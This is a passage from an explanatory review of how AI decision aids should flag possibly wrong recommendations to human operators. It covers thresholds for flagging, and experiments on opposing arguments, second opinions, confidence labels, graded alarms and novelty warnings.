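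People often disagree about the values, so it helps to calculate the threshold for several. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for a system that decides whether to keep a donated kidney on the standard allocation sequence. It weights the error of wrongly keeping a kidney on the sequence at 1 and the error of wrongly taking one off at β, which gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + β). The main results use β = 0.5, so a kidney stays on the sequence if the estimated probability that it belongs there is at least two thirds. Across the study's range of β, from 0.1 to 9, the threshold falls from 91% to 10%. If a decision stays the same across most of such a range, the people involved don't need to settle their disagreement first.

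The strength of evidence needed to reach the threshold depends on the base rate of errors. At the 13% threshold, a signal has to be about 3 times as common on wrong recommendations as on right ones if the system is wrong 5% of the time, and 15 times as common if it is wrong 1% of the time. A threshold that worked for last year's system may therefore produce mostly useless flags after an upgrade lowers the error rate.

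Improving the flag itself could also lower the threshold. If the flag showed the contradicting record directly, operators might need only one minute to check it and wrongly overturn only 1% of right answers. With stakes of 60 minutes, the threshold would then fall from 13% to about 4%, so many more defeaters would be worth showing. If operators defer to the system so strongly that a flag leads them to correct only 10% of errors, the threshold rises to 67%. Undercutting and rebutting defeaters may also need separate thresholds, because an operator who learns only that the output is unreliable still has to find the answer, which probably takes longer and succeeds less often.

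### Estimating the chance of error

Designers can convert a raw signal, such as a disagreement score or a distance from the training data, into a probability much as they calibrate a system's confidence, by measuring what share of past recommendations were wrong in each band of signal strength. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) similarly fitted a curve from the signal to the measured frequency of hazards, for a system that listens for hazards a driver cannot see. The curve cut the expected calibration error from 0.167 to 0.034 on recordings that were not used to fit it.

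Estimating the error rate in a band takes many cases. Ten errors in 86 extra flags give an estimate of 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%. That range covers most of the thresholds in the stakes table, so 1,000 past cases are not enough to choose between the loose and strict settings unless the stakes are very lopsided.

The security framework responds to uncertainty by showing more flags. It also raises an alert when its confidence is slightly below the threshold but its uncertainty is high, on the grounds that analysts should investigate vague alerts. This in effect lowers the threshold for some cases without recording why. If misses are worse than the original figures implied, it is better to raise B and recalculate, because the extra flags then follow from a stated value of B.

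### When time is limited

The rule assumes that an organisation can always buy more operator time. If the hours are fixed, the designer can instead rank possible flags by their net benefit per minute, (prB − (1 − p)wL) / T, and show them from the top until the time runs out. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) likewise formulates the choice of thresholds as maximising expected utility for a fixed amount of human review.

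A designer can also cap the false-alarm rate and then catch as many errors as possible within that limit. *Evidence of Absence* uses this method and converts the cap into false alarms per hour of driving without hazards. A 1% cap produced 58 false alarms an hour, a 2% cap produced 107, and a 5% cap produced 262. These figures are rough because the hazard-free recordings lasted only about six minutes, but they show that a cap that looks strict can still allow about one false alarm a minute. Designers of decision aids can easily do the same conversion. An operator who handles 200 recommendations a day would spend about 80 minutes on flags at the loose setting and 30 at the strict one.

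The closest published calculation to the worked example concerns SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, so they want to catch errors before paying. Chohlas-Wood's *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that compares the documents in each file with what the caseworker entered. Most of the errors are human, but the arithmetic is the same. He assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, that 80% of its flags point to real errors, and that reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors among them.

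At these rates, 100 flags take 500 minutes and lead to 64 corrections, or about 8 minutes per correction. The alternative was a statistical model that ranks cases by risk but doesn't point to a particular error, so reviewers have to search whole sections of a file. Each section takes 10 minutes, and reviewers have a 50% chance of correcting any error there. If a fifth of the sections contained an error, each correction would take 100 minutes. In the simulation, risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with AI flags, and the combination kept its advantage when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions.

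The assumption about precision is the most doubtful. Chohlas-Wood set it at 80% for every state and type of error, but a real checker's precision would be lower where errors were rarer. He also assumes that reviewers dismiss false flags, so these take up time but never lead to a wrong reversal. The time estimate is easier to check. One state timed experienced caseworkers, who needed under 5 minutes to check a case for errors in income and about 7.5 minutes for a broader review.

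### The operator changes with the threshold

Engineers have traditionally tuned an alarm by its own hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed mathematically why this goes wrong when a person monitors the same process. They modelled the alarm and the human as two detectors with partly overlapping information. The threshold that was best for the alarm alone was not best for the pair, and setting it according to the operator's workload could bring large gains. In the worked example, the signal makes 39 mistakes at the strict setting (20 missed errors and 19 false flags) and 105 at the loose one. Yet the loose setting leaves fewer wrong decisions, and would be the better choice if operators had time to spare.

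The example holds operators' behaviour fixed at 70% and 5%, but real operators' behaviour will vary. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, participants responded quickly to warnings with high precision and mostly slowly to those with low precision. Given the bonuses and penalties they faced, this was close to the best strategy, so a slow response isn't necessarily careless. If people respond less as flags multiply, the loose setting is worse than it appears in the example.

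A threshold can also change what operators conclude from the evidence. Knocton and colleagues had 70 students search for mines with an aid that raised false alarms on either 12% or 24% of the mine-free images. Students who did not know the rate were more inclined to report a mine when it was higher, while those who knew it were almost equally inclined to report one at both rates. Telling operators how often flags are false is easy, and here it kept their judgement steadier, although it did not make them better at finding mines. Neither setting helped much. Students were right on 81% and 82% of the images with the aid, and on 84% without it once they had practised.

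Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar shift among 290 people who judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. Those who received AI recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than those who worked alone, but their accuracy and d′ were not significantly different. Counting right answers would not have revealed the change. A flag could plausibly have the opposite effect, making operators more willing to reject any flagged recommendation without making them better at telling which ones are wrong.

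That effect could change which setting is better. Correcting 70% of flagged errors and overturning 5% of flagged right answers corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2. If operators became more suspicious with the same d′, they might correct 91% and overturn 20%. Net corrections would then fall from 23 to 17 at the loose setting and rise from 20 to 23 at the strict one.

At the loose setting, 70% of flagged recommendations are right, compared with 39% at the strict one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people taking advice from an AI, finds that leaning towards the advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate. Operators who see flags from a loose setting should therefore usually still lean towards the recommendation, and they need training or instructions to do so.

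## Showing the case against a recommendation

Once a flag is worth showing, the designer has to decide what it contains. A flag triggered by a rebutting defeater can give the operator reasons to think that a different answer is right. Researchers have tested displays that do this by presenting arguments for both answers, adding a second opinion or an AI critic, or dropping the recommendation and leaving the operator with the evidence. Almost all of the experiments showed the opposing material on every case, with no threshold for flagging, but they are still the closest available evidence on how people handle a case against a recommendation.

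### Arguments for both answers

An early test used ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each about facts in Wikipedia. Other people had written the claims to be misleading, though half were true. One group saw only the claim, another also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages, and a third saw the claim and a short explanation in which ChatGPT gave its verdict. The table splits the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, even for participants who never saw it.

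| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Accuracy overall | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% | |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1.0 |

People who read the explanations spent about as long on the wrong ones as on the right ones, which suggests that they weren't telling them apart. If people kept behaving as in the table, reading the explanation would still beat reading the passages, despite this over-reliance, whenever ChatGPT was right more than about 70% of the time. It was right on 78% of the claims. If it were right on 95%, the explanation would lead by about 7 percentage points.

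A fourth group saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, with no verdict. This reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations. But the group did worse on claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right, and overall it was no more accurate than the people who read the passages.

One of the true claims stated that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The case against it wrongly treated proposals for future missions as evidence of a second visit, and Neptune's 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13". A careful reader can dismiss both points, but a stronger model would write a more convincing case against the same true claim.

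Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a similar display for research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways that people can check AI systems more capable than themselves. They gave 192 people hard two-option questions from fields the participants did not know. GPT-4 got 75% of the questions right, and the researchers told participants it was usually but not always right. Everyone could question GPT-4 freely, but half first had to read its arguments for both answers.

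Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. GPT-4 got only a quarter of the questions wrong, so even a small loss on the others could cancel the gain. In a second experiment, people checked GPT-4's long answers by searching online, and some received a research plan from GPT-4. People with and without the plan became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong.

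#### Explaining a conflict in the evidence

A display can also point out where the system's own sources disagree. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, with an AI system's predictions and its certainty as a percentage. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the uncertainty that named agreements and conflicts in the evidence, and a third got no explanation. Everyone could open the two source documents in the same window, and then chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

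| Explanation | Used the prediction when it was right | Used the prediction when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. The small difference between the two explanations looks like general caution, since people who read about the uncertainty used both right and wrong predictions slightly less often.

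Software can report a conflict in the evidence where none exists. One explanation concerned the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A source denied that a professor had said this, and the denial repeated the words "never generate". The software extracted those words and listed them as a reason to be less certain that the claim was false. A designer who lets a model pick out opposing passages should check that each one still opposes the recommendation when read in context.

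The source documents probably mattered more than the explanations. All but three participants opened at least one document, whereas people in earlier studies followed only 10–28% of the links they were offered. In the pilot sessions, when the researchers asked whether the claim was true, people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers had to change the question and add a time limit to get people to consider the AI's prediction at all. The explanations partly replaced this reading. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups.

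#### Contrasts that defend the recommendation

The term "contrastive explanation" also covers displays that explain why the AI's answer is better than an alternative, but these are not defeaters. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose the best exercise for fictional characters with help from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. One display named the exercise many people would pick and explained why the AI's choice was better.

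People who saw this contrast learned more than people who saw an ordinary explanation, scoring 47% against 39% on later tasks without AI. But both groups followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions. The design made these mistakes hard to avoid, because when the AI was wrong, the alternative in the contrast was wrong too. A contrast can only help an operator reject a recommendation if it sometimes favours the right answer.

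### Second opinions

A second opinion can be shorter than an argument because it may be only another answer. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments in which people saw a second opinion along with an AI recommendation. When the second opinion always appeared, people over-relied less on the AI and were more confident in their correct decisions, but they also rejected more of the AI's correct recommendations. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from other people or from another AI model.

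The worked example of an independent checker shows how this can happen. The checker disagreed with 45 of the main system's 50 errors and with 95 of its 950 right answers. An operator who cannot tell which adviser is right might side with each half the time when they disagree, which would correct about 23 errors and overturn about 48 right answers. The operator therefore has good reason to look more closely at each disagreement, but little reason to switch without doing so. If the two models share errors, the ratio of corrected errors to overturned right answers is even worse.

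*Does More Advice Help?* also tested letting people ask peers for an opinion when they wanted one. In some cases this showed potential to reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance, probably because people ask when something already seems wrong and so get second opinions on cases with more errors. Optional peer advice would not help an operator who confidently follows a wrong recommendation.

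### A language model as devil's advocate

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view. A language model can easily do this, arguing against either the AI's recommendation or the operators' own opinion.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues that compared three displays on a simple text classification task. One recommended an answer, another listed the features for and against each possible answer, and the third showed only the features that counted against the participant's own choice. No display, including the recommendation, was best on every measure.

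Presenting opposing arguments to a group can create a social problem. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles that people give language models in decisions, reports work by Chiang and colleagues on groups that used AI advice. A language model acting as devil's advocate had little effect on how appropriately the groups used the advice when it was mainly meant to challenge the majority. Members tended to treat it as a person, and Chiang and colleagues suspected that this made them feel challenged and less willing to join in. Criticising the AI's recommendation avoids this problem to some extent, since no member has to defend it.

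#### Juniors among seniors

An AI critic might also help a person who has doubts but hesitates to voice them. During the Vincennes encounter, the commander of the nearby frigate USS Sides did not think the aircraft was a threat, but he said nothing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tried to recreate this situation with 48 people in 12 online groups. Each group had three "seniors", who could supposedly decide whether the one "junior" earned a bonus. The seniors and juniors received different briefings so that they would favour different options.

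Each group held two 20-minute discussions, one about which employee to promote and one about which contractor to hire. In one discussion, a system built on GPT-4o summarised the emerging consensus and posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. Participants then rated the discussion from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Without the AI | With the AI | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak, everyone | 5.4 | 5.7 | No |
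| Satisfaction with the process, everyone | 5.1 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the decision, everyone | 5.3 | 5.9 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the decision, juniors | 4.1 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Mental workload, everyone | 3.9 | 4.1 | No |

In interviews, juniors said they felt less isolated. One recalled, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted the effort was worthwhile if the group would reach the same decision anyway, and preferred to do without the AI. A senior found the AI useful as a trigger at first but increasingly ignored it.

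The tasks had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the groups made better decisions. Lee and colleagues think the AI worked mainly by making disagreement feel more acceptable, and that the content of its arguments mattered less. If so, it could help when someone in the group already knows of the defeater, but it would be less useful to an operator working alone. The AI also spoke every eight messages regardless of what the group had said, so its interventions didn't indicate when the group was wrong.

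### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed the evaluative AI that Kornowicz tested. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proposal. In Miller's example, a system for skin cancer rules out unlikely conditions, keeps several plausible ones and lists the evidence for and against each. The doctor decides which to explore and makes the diagnosis. Miller expects this to reduce fixation on a single answer. The approach also takes more effort, so he proposes it for infrequent, medium- or high-stakes decisions where the expert has time.

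In this design, every answer comes with some evidence against it, so its presence is not a special warning. Kornowicz's participants made little use of this evidence. Two later experiments, one with word puzzles and the other with clinicians, provide more complete results.

#### Word puzzles

In Benk and Miller's theme-judging experiment, 290 participants saw sets of 16 words, some of them decoys that suggested a false theme. Everyone did ten rounds with feedback, then ten without. GPT-4 had produced the AI's output in advance, and the researchers adjusted it to be right 70% of the time.

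The task had five versions. One had no AI, and one gave only a recommendation. Two others added either an explanation with uncertainty cues or a tool for exploring alternative interpretations. The last let participants explore the evidence and uncertainty but gave no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the versions. Participants were slowest when they had evidence without a recommendation, at 48.5 seconds per case, and fastest with only a recommendation, at 28.9 seconds. At 200 cases a day, that difference comes to about 65 minutes.

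The versions did differ in the criterion c, the amount of evidence people needed before reporting a theme. In the statistical model, c was about 1.16 without AI, so people were reluctant to report a theme. The last two columns below illustrate what the shifts would mean for people with a hypothetical d′ of 1.

| Version | Change in c | Real themes found | False themes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
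| No AI | | 25% | 5% |
| Evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) | 28% | 6% |
| Recommendation only | −0.19 | 32% | 7% |
| Recommendation and tool for exploring alternatives | −0.21 | 33% | 7% |
| Recommendation, explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 | 37% | 9% |

The row with the exploration tool is the most relevant to defeaters. People could examine other interpretations alongside the recommendation, but their standard of evidence fell about as much as when they saw only a recommendation.

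Benk and Miller call the lower standard a "hidden bias". Whether it does harm depends on the task. If half of the sets contained a theme, people without AI were too cautious, and the lower standard would have brought them slightly closer to the best one. The same change would be worrying where a "yes" means accusing someone of a crime. The study does not report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, so it cannot show whether the evidence-only version reduced over-reliance.

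Knowing more about the task improved participants' d′ but did not affect their criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but this goes well beyond their data, since the participants were members of the public doing word puzzles.

#### Injured children

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested a display for emergency teams that treat severely injured children. Thirty-five clinicians from six US health systems listened to 12 simulated cases, each about a minute and a half long, and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. They had 30 seconds after each recording to finish. The researchers chose only cases that a risk model placed on the borderline for one of the two treatments, because these are hard to decide.

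In some cases the clinicians had no AI. In others, a screen collected the vital signs and findings as the recording mentioned them and marked the abnormal ones. In the remaining cases, the same screen also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end. The simulated AI gave each clinician nine correct and three incorrect recommendations, and the clinicians knew it could make mistakes.

With both the information and the recommendation, the odds of a right decision were 1.8 times those without AI, a significant improvement. With the information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which was not significant. For a clinician who would be right 55% of the time without help, these ratios correspond to about 69% and 61%. Results with the two displays did not differ significantly (p = 0.15), so the experiment shows that the full display helped, but not that the recommendation was responsible.

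The recommendations came late, and this limited their effect:

| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 306 | 102 |
| Clinician had moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Saw it, final answer right | 132 | 36 |
| Saw it, final answer wrong | 69 | 34 |
| Saw it, ran out of time | 2 | 1 |
| Changed a wrong answer to the right one after seeing it | 15 | 1 |

Wrong recommendations led clinicians to abandon a right answer only twice. Among those who saw the recommendation, 65% of final answers were right when it was right and 51% when it was wrong, but people who had already chosen an answer account for most of both figures. Part of the advantage must come from something other than the difference between the displays, because the displays were identical until the recommendation appeared, yet the answers clinicians settled on during the recording were right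 64% of the time on one and 55% on the other. These figures exclude clinicians who later changed their answers, but there were too few of them to explain most of the gap.

Some clinicians had already formed an opinion, so a conflicting recommendation served as evidence against it. One emergency physician wrote that such a recommendation "made me step back and consider why the AI was recommending something". A neutral summary did not prompt them to reconsider in this way. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure look for evidence that supports their first answer, and that the information display did not challenge this tendency.

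The researchers sketched a layout that separated the findings for an intervention from those against it. In interviews, several physicians preferred a layout that highlighted abnormal values and changes over time, and the final display followed that preference, so the study didn't quite test Miller's proposal. An organised list of findings is easier to read in an emergency than a two-sided case, but the clinician has to notice which findings count against the plan.

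#### Building on the operator's own reasoning

Software can also respond to what the operator already thinks. In the study by Reicherts and colleagues, 21 people used two kinds of AI assistant to put together a portfolio of investment funds for a cautious 40-year-old. One recommended funds, and the other asked participants to write down their reasoning and inserted comments pointing out gaps in it. The comments led to slightly better portfolios, though with so few participants this difference is only suggestive. The comments also fitted better into people's thinking, while the recommendations gave them more new ideas for less effort. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred.

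Sporsem and colleagues came to a similar view while studying the development of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Explanations of the model's inner workings did not satisfy the clinicians, but a simple graph of its prediction did, because they could compare it with their own assessment. Only nine infants took part, and the team showed clinicians each prediction after they had decided on treatment. The study therefore shows what made clinicians trust the system, but not whether their decisions improved.

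### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict among these findings comes from differences in study design: the quality of the opposing evidence, whether people could judge it, and how often it appeared against correct answers. Showing arguments for both sides helped when the system was wrong but not overall. Removing the recommendation preserved people's standard of evidence in one experiment and brought no clear benefit in another.

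#### The quality of the opposing evidence

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether written analyses help people use AI recommendations. Some participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using an AI model that was right 76% of the time. Others predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, using a model that was right 62% of the time. GPT-4 wrote a comment on each feature of the case, for example that ten years of education made a high income less likely.

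The comments did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance in either task, whether the 284 participants saw them one at a time or all at once. The prompt probably contributed to this, because it instructed GPT-4 to explain how the features supported the recommendation and described the study's aim as increasing trust in AI advice. Some comments still contradicted the recommendation, but participants had to find them among seven or eight comments.

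In a follow-up with 844 people, software chose which comments to show. It predicted what each person would have decided alone, combined that prediction with the AI's recommendation to get a target answer, and picked the comments most likely to move the person towards that target. On income, 11% of the comments shown supported the recommendation when the target differed from it, compared with 64% when the two agreed.

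This significantly reduced over-reliance in both tasks compared with every other AI display, but did not significantly change under-reliance. Accuracy was significantly higher than with the recommendation alone on the income task, but not on the reoffending task. People saw about three selected comments per case, compared with five when comments appeared in random order. When the researchers showed everyone the same number of comments, selected comments still led to more accurate decisions.

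Both experiments used the same kind of GPT-4 comments, but in the second the software showed mostly opposing comments when it had a reason to doubt the recommendation, and mostly supporting ones when it did not. This is the strongest evidence in this group for a defeater that depends on a signal. The method is also risky because the software held back comments that pointed the other way, and Li and colleagues warn that it could steer people towards any answer. A display that selects evidence should tell the operator so and let the operator see the rest.

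#### The operator's ability to judge

An argument helps only people who can tell whether it is good. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and deferring to the model when you don't. If so, people contributed their own knowledge rather than finding errors by questioning the model, and their knowledge adds less as models come to know more.

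In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, AI consultants argued for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one the other half. People agreed more with the stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result. Better writing makes the case for either answer more persuasive, so improving the model that writes the case against a recommendation may not help operators.

A flag against a recommendation should give operators a fact they can check and one sentence connecting it to the recommendation. A pilot can read an altimeter and a tax official can compare two addresses, but few operators can judge a fluent paragraph about a subject they don't know. In the study by Warren and colleagues, participants could look at the documents, and those who trusted the AI less used them more. However, people without any information about the sources treated statistics as a mark of credibility.

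#### Plausible objections to right answers

Opposing material that appears on every case is mostly opposing right answers. The rule for showing a flag then applies with p as the system's overall error rate. As before, r is the extra share of wrong recommendations that operators reject because of the display, and w the extra share of right ones. If both kinds of mistake matter equally and reading the display costs no time, it improves decisions only if

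r / w > (1 − p) / p

ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of the claims, so the drop in acceptance of wrong answers (r) has to be about 3.5 times the drop in acceptance of right ones (w) to avoid making decisions worse overall. Warren and colleagues made half of the predictions wrong, so equal drops would have cancelled out. For a system that is right 95% of the time, r has to be 19 times w. A display that reduced over-reliance by 20 percentage points would then make decisions worse overall if operators also rejected right recommendations just over 1 percentage point more often.

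The systems in these experiments were right between 50% and 78% of the time, and systems that organisations keep will often be more accurate. The results therefore probably overstate the benefit of always showing the opposing case. Doing so can still be justified when one kind of error is worse than the other, as with a possible tumour.

Designers can improve the ratio by showing the opposing case only when a signal flags the recommendation as more likely to be wrong, which raises p where operators see that case. At the loose setting of the earlier example, 30% of flagged recommendations are wrong, so r needs to be only 2.3 times w. Designers can also choose evidence that is hard to produce against a right answer. A language model can write a case against any claim, as it did for Neptune, but a flight schedule rarely lists a fighter as a passenger flight.

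## Warning that the system may be unreliable here

Arguments, second opinions and records can suggest a different answer, but many signals only give operators a reason to doubt the recommendation. These undercutting defeaters include reports of low confidence and warnings that a case is unlike the system's training data. Operators may understand such a warning and still decide as they would have without it, because it gives them nothing to do. If so, a useful warning has to include something to check next. Experiments on related displays support part of this idea.

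### Confidence that changes from case to case

The classic result in favour of confidence displays is from McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw its confidence, which changed with conditions. The pilots who saw its confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

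Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found no such benefit. They asked 131 students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students learned in training that the labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance that the recommendation was right, and the labels were accurate. The last column of the table follows from the other two columns and the program's accuracy.

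| Missions | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence label | 88% | 73% | 84 |
| With a label | 89% | 72% | 85 |
| Labelled "highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 88 |
| Labelled "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 82 |

Students clearly noticed the labels. They took longer over "somewhat confident" recommendations and rejected more of them, whether right or wrong. They decided faster on "highly confident" recommendations and accepted more of them, again whether right or wrong. Their d′, which measures how well they told right recommendations from wrong ones, did not differ significantly between the two labels. Since the labels appeared equally often, the extra caution and trust roughly cancelled out.

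In half of the missions, every student also saw how the program had scored each vehicle. Seeing the scores increased their acceptance of right recommendations from 86% to 91% and made their correct decisions about a second faster. It barely changed how often they rejected wrong recommendations (73% with the scores, 72% without). Students could have noticed the errors by comparing the chart with the map. If the program had overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the chart. But the display showed all the scoring each time without indicating which parts to check.

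Tatasciore and colleagues offer a reason why confidence information helped the pilots but not the students. The pilots' aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low, so rejecting every low-confidence recommendation was a good strategy, even though it meant rejecting the correct ones too. Some pilots reported doing this. The students' program was still right 60% of the time when "somewhat confident", so rejecting all of those recommendations would have made their decisions worse.

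The students also had little to gain. In practice missions without the program, they chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. If they had accepted every "highly confident" recommendation and chosen for the other missions themselves with the same accuracy, they would have made about 87 correct decisions per 100, only two more than they did.

Tatasciore and colleagues also offer workload as an explanation. In earlier studies that found benefits from graded information, participants had a second task, which left them less time to check each recommendation, so they may have relied more on being told how reliable it was. The students had only one task and used about 11 of the 25 seconds allowed for each mission. An operator who has time to check everything gains little from learning which cases need checking most. Nobody has tested this explanation by adding a second task to the same experiment,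 but it fits the evidence on alarms.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has several levels, such as yellow for "possibly" and red for "probably", so a yellow alert is in effect an alarm with low confidence. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alarms with ordinary on/off alarms while participants handled a second task. Participants did better on both tasks with the graded alarms and trusted them more. The on/off alarm's alerts were right 43% of the time, and people responded to about 70% of them. The graded system divided the alerts into red ones, right 88% of the time, and yellow ones, right 29% of the time. People responded to 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the yellow.

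In a follow-up, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk studied how people use the levels. They had 44 students play control-room operators in a chemical plant. The students calculated orders while an alarm system inspected 100 containers, 30% of them faulty. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container, and no information about it beyond the alarm system's output.

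| System | Alert | How often the alert was right | Alerts that led to a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-level | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three-level | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-level | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four-level | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four-level | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with an on/off alarm, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer faults, which is consistent with their ignoring yellow alerts. With three levels they ignored 40 yellow alerts, about 12 of which would have been real faults, compared with 30 ignored alerts with the on/off alarm, about 13 of which would have been real.

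The students with four levels seem to have reduced them to two, since they acted on most red and amber alerts and ignored yellow. Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that an on/off alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well. Ignoring yellow alerts was sensible because students lost the same number of points for an unnecessary repair as for a missed fault, but it would be a bad policy in a plant where a missed fault does much more harm. When operators have nothing to check, they can only obey or ignore a warning about reliability.

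When Wiczorek and Manzey's participants could check alerts against the raw data, they handled alerts better with both the on/off alarm and the graded alarm. Checking took effort away from the second task with the on/off alarm but not with the graded one, presumably because graded alarms let people save their checks for doubtful alerts. Performance was best when people had graded alarms and a way to check them. The checks have to be easy, though. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no advantage for graded alarms when checking the evidence took more effort.

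### Cases unlike the training data

A novelty warning alerts the operator that a case differs from those the system learned from. The closest test is in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. They asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments using a simple model that added $350,000 for every bathroom. The model did not use the number of bedrooms, so it priced small one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms far too high.

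In two early experiments, some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only the price it predicted. Those who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price for the strangest apartment, although they could easily have worked out the mistake from the formula. There was no such difference in a third experiment, in which people first wrote down their own estimate. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd features.

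They tested such a warning with 800 new participants, half of whom saw a red message on the two strange apartments: "This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms." A second line asked them to take this into account. People who saw the message moved significantly further from the model's price on both apartments. The message also removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Without it, people who saw the formula again did worse than those who didn't.

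This message named the two features whose combination made the case unusual, and anyone who has lived in an apartment can judge what a third bathroom is worth to a single occupant. A message such as "this input is unlike the training data" would have given participants much less to work with. No group saw the vaguer message, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from naming the features.

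It also does not show how the message would affect people when the model is right. The message appeared only on apartments that the researchers had designed to fool the model, whereas a real novelty check also flags many cases that the system handles correctly. This could matter a good deal, because people in the earlier experiments would have done better, on average, to accept the model's price for ordinary apartments than to adjust it.

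### Contradictions inside an answer

A language model sometimes contradicts itself within one answer, which gives people a reason to doubt that answer even if they don't know the right one. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first noticed people using this cue while watching 16 participants answer questions with ChatGPT. One participant had to say whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant spent three more rounds checking individual facts and reached the right answer.

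General prompts for ChatGPT to criticize its own answers worked less well. Participants could use suggested prompts, including one asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong, but they ended up with the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases.

The researchers then gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Participants did not know that Theta was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, and some with both.

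| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

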